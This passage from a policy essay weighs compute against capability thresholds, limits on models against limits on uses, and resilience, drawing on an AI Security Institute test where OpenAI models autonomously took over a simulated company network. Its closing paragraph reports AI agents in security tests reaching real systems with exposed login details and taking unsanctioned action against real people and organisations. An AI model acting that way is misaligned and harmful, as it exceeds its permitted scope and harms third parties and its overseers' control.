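and stays under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and goes over.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year every developer uses four times as much compute, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third. The leading developer starts with just enough compute for a model with a dangerous new capability, and a smaller developer starts with a hundredth of that amount.

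| Year | Leading developer | Smaller developer | Needed for the original capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²³ |

The smaller developer can build the dangerous capability after about one year and ten months, but does not cross the threshold until about three years and four months. For the roughly 18 months in between, the rule does not cover a model of the kind it was meant to catch. By the time the rule covers the smaller developer too, the leader is using a hundred times the threshold and the original capability is probably common.

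A fixed threshold for training compute can be too high and too low within a few years. As models grow, the rule covers more of them without any official deciding to extend it. This did not happen with the knife ban, because pocket knives stay about the same size. Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses while running. The AI Security Institute has found that letting AI agents use more of this computing during tests changes how capable they appear.

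The alternative is a threshold based on what a model can do. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems or, given only a broad goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Cheaper training does not make this definition obsolete, but somebody has to keep building tests that are hard enough.

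### Does hacking ability resemble a nail clipper?

The nail clipper became the standard example of overreach because hardly anyone could do serious harm with one. The comparison with AI is weakest on this point. On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described two OpenAI models that had taken over a simulated company network without human help.

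Zero Energy is the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, and it took five months to design, build and secure. The institute planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). In April, the best model the institute had tested finished a much easier network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

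Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several differences between the test and a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that protect the public version. No security staff were watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords. But the models had no internet access, and the institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

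The setup error probably matters most, because it makes the test better evidence of what the models can do once inside a network than of whether they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately. Still, real attackers often get inside with a stolen password, and $168 would be a low price for the rest of the job.

Among the earlier cases, a capability like this is closest to ammonium nitrate, which is useful but can destroy a building. The same model also translates letters and repairs payroll software, and these abilities are about as dangerous as nail clippers. A rule that covers the whole model, as the order on Fable did, takes away the low-risk abilities along with the dangerous one.

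The size of the possible loss can outweigh all the differences between objects and software. Stewart and Mueller's break-even test, p > C/(rL), shows how, using invented figures. Suppose a limit costs users $1 billion a year (C) and stops a tenth of serious attempts (r). If a successful attack does $10 million of damage (L), the limit breaks even at 1,000 attempts a year (p). If it does $10 billion of damage, the limit breaks even at one attempt a year. But if nine in ten of the attackers it would stop can use an open model instead, the limit stops only 1 percent of attempts, and the break-even point rises from one attempt a year to ten.

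Attackers already use such substitutes. The NCSC said in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, partly because of "cheap, capable open models". None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the agency thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Limits on GPT-6.2 Astra would probably not have prevented these attacks. They may matter more for the attacks that Zero Energy points to, at least until an open model matches Astra. OpenAI released Astra in mid-November, so at a lag of 4 to 7 months that would happen between mid-March and mid-June 2027.

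### Early limits or stronger defences

Supporters of early, broad limits can point to how often AI surprises the people who build and test it. Henry de Zoete, who runs the AI Security Institute, said that its staff had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". If nobody knows which ability will become dangerous next, a narrow rule based on the last incident may miss it. Waiting for proof of harm is also riskier when nobody can withdraw the software that causes it. Attackers can try a new model the day it is released, while a company has to worry about breaking its own systems. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

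The best-known opposing case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that policy on catastrophic risks should aim above all at resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They later replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable risks justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies can release.

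In that reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure more extraordinary if it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people not responsible for it, or bypasses normal rulemaking. The order on Fable did all three. The knife ban of September 2001 restricted innocent passengers and began as an emergency order, but it followed a real attack.

Their main objection is that limits on access depend on a single chokepoint. Governments could enforce nuclear agreements, at enormous cost, because bombs need enriched uranium. AI needs no equally scarce material, and its core methods are public. If limits delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, a government that wants to keep them working has to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps license every release and control the movements of researchers. A discovery that made training much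 cheaper could still make all of these limits ineffective.

They would rather strengthen the places where attacks do damage, much as a stronger cockpit door protects an aeroplane. In computer security, that means paying people to report flaws and using AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. In biology, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker used AI.

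Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical example is automated tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers. For years anyone has been able to download these tools, which search on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained a great deal from them, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. The comparison has become weaker since Zero Energy, because the Astra models planned the break-in, built tools for it and carried it out, whereas a person has to carry out the attack after a fuzzer finds a flaw.

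Events in the autumn of 2026 gave both sides some support. In September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then reported a rise in attacks that involved familiar weaknesses. Better basic security could have stopped much of it, but many organisations had neglected that work for years. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, blaming vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long". The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) calls for urgent investment in resilience, which suggests that Britain is not yet resilient enough.

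Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at building resilience, which takes new laws, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with an order. They also admit that attackers can use a new technology without the slow reorganisation that businesses need. They accept that limits on access might help in the short run and that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare.

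Both sides could therefore support a short delay. They disagree much more about lasting limits, and the airport record gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about escalation. The knife ban may have offered some protection until airlines fitted hardened cockpit doors, but it stayed in place afterward, and Congress later made it harder to lift.

### Rules about models or about uses

A government could also regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves. Wang, Selbst and colleagues favour this approach in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026). Evaluators can run repeatable tests of a system built for one task, such as scoring loan applicants, against known outcomes. A general-purpose model has no single task to test. Using it to draft contracts carries very different risks from using it to write children's stories, so a rule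 about the model has to rely on properties that every use shares, such as size or training compute. Wang and colleagues say that these properties are often poor proxies for harm and that the resulting rules tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

This is persuasive for banks and employers, which mostly obey the law and can show an inspector how they use AI. It is less persuasive for criminals. Someone who breaks into a company's network is already committing a crime, and another rule about using AI to do it will not deter them. For such cases, Wang and colleagues would examine the whole chain of events that leads to a harm and strengthen other constraints along it, an approach close to resilience. Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, when it argued for rules on models.

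Congress faced a similar choice over bomb-making instructions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill to restrict them. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. Like Gregg's plan for encryption, the broad limit never became law, even though this time the bombers' method was beyond doubt.

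However, a rule based on the user's intent does not cover an AI agent that does something nobody asked for. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. The AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A ban on malicious use would not have applied, because the people running these tests had legitimate purposes. A duty on either the developer or the tester to contain the models would have covered these cases. Better protection of the login details would also have stopped some of the agents without any rule about AI.
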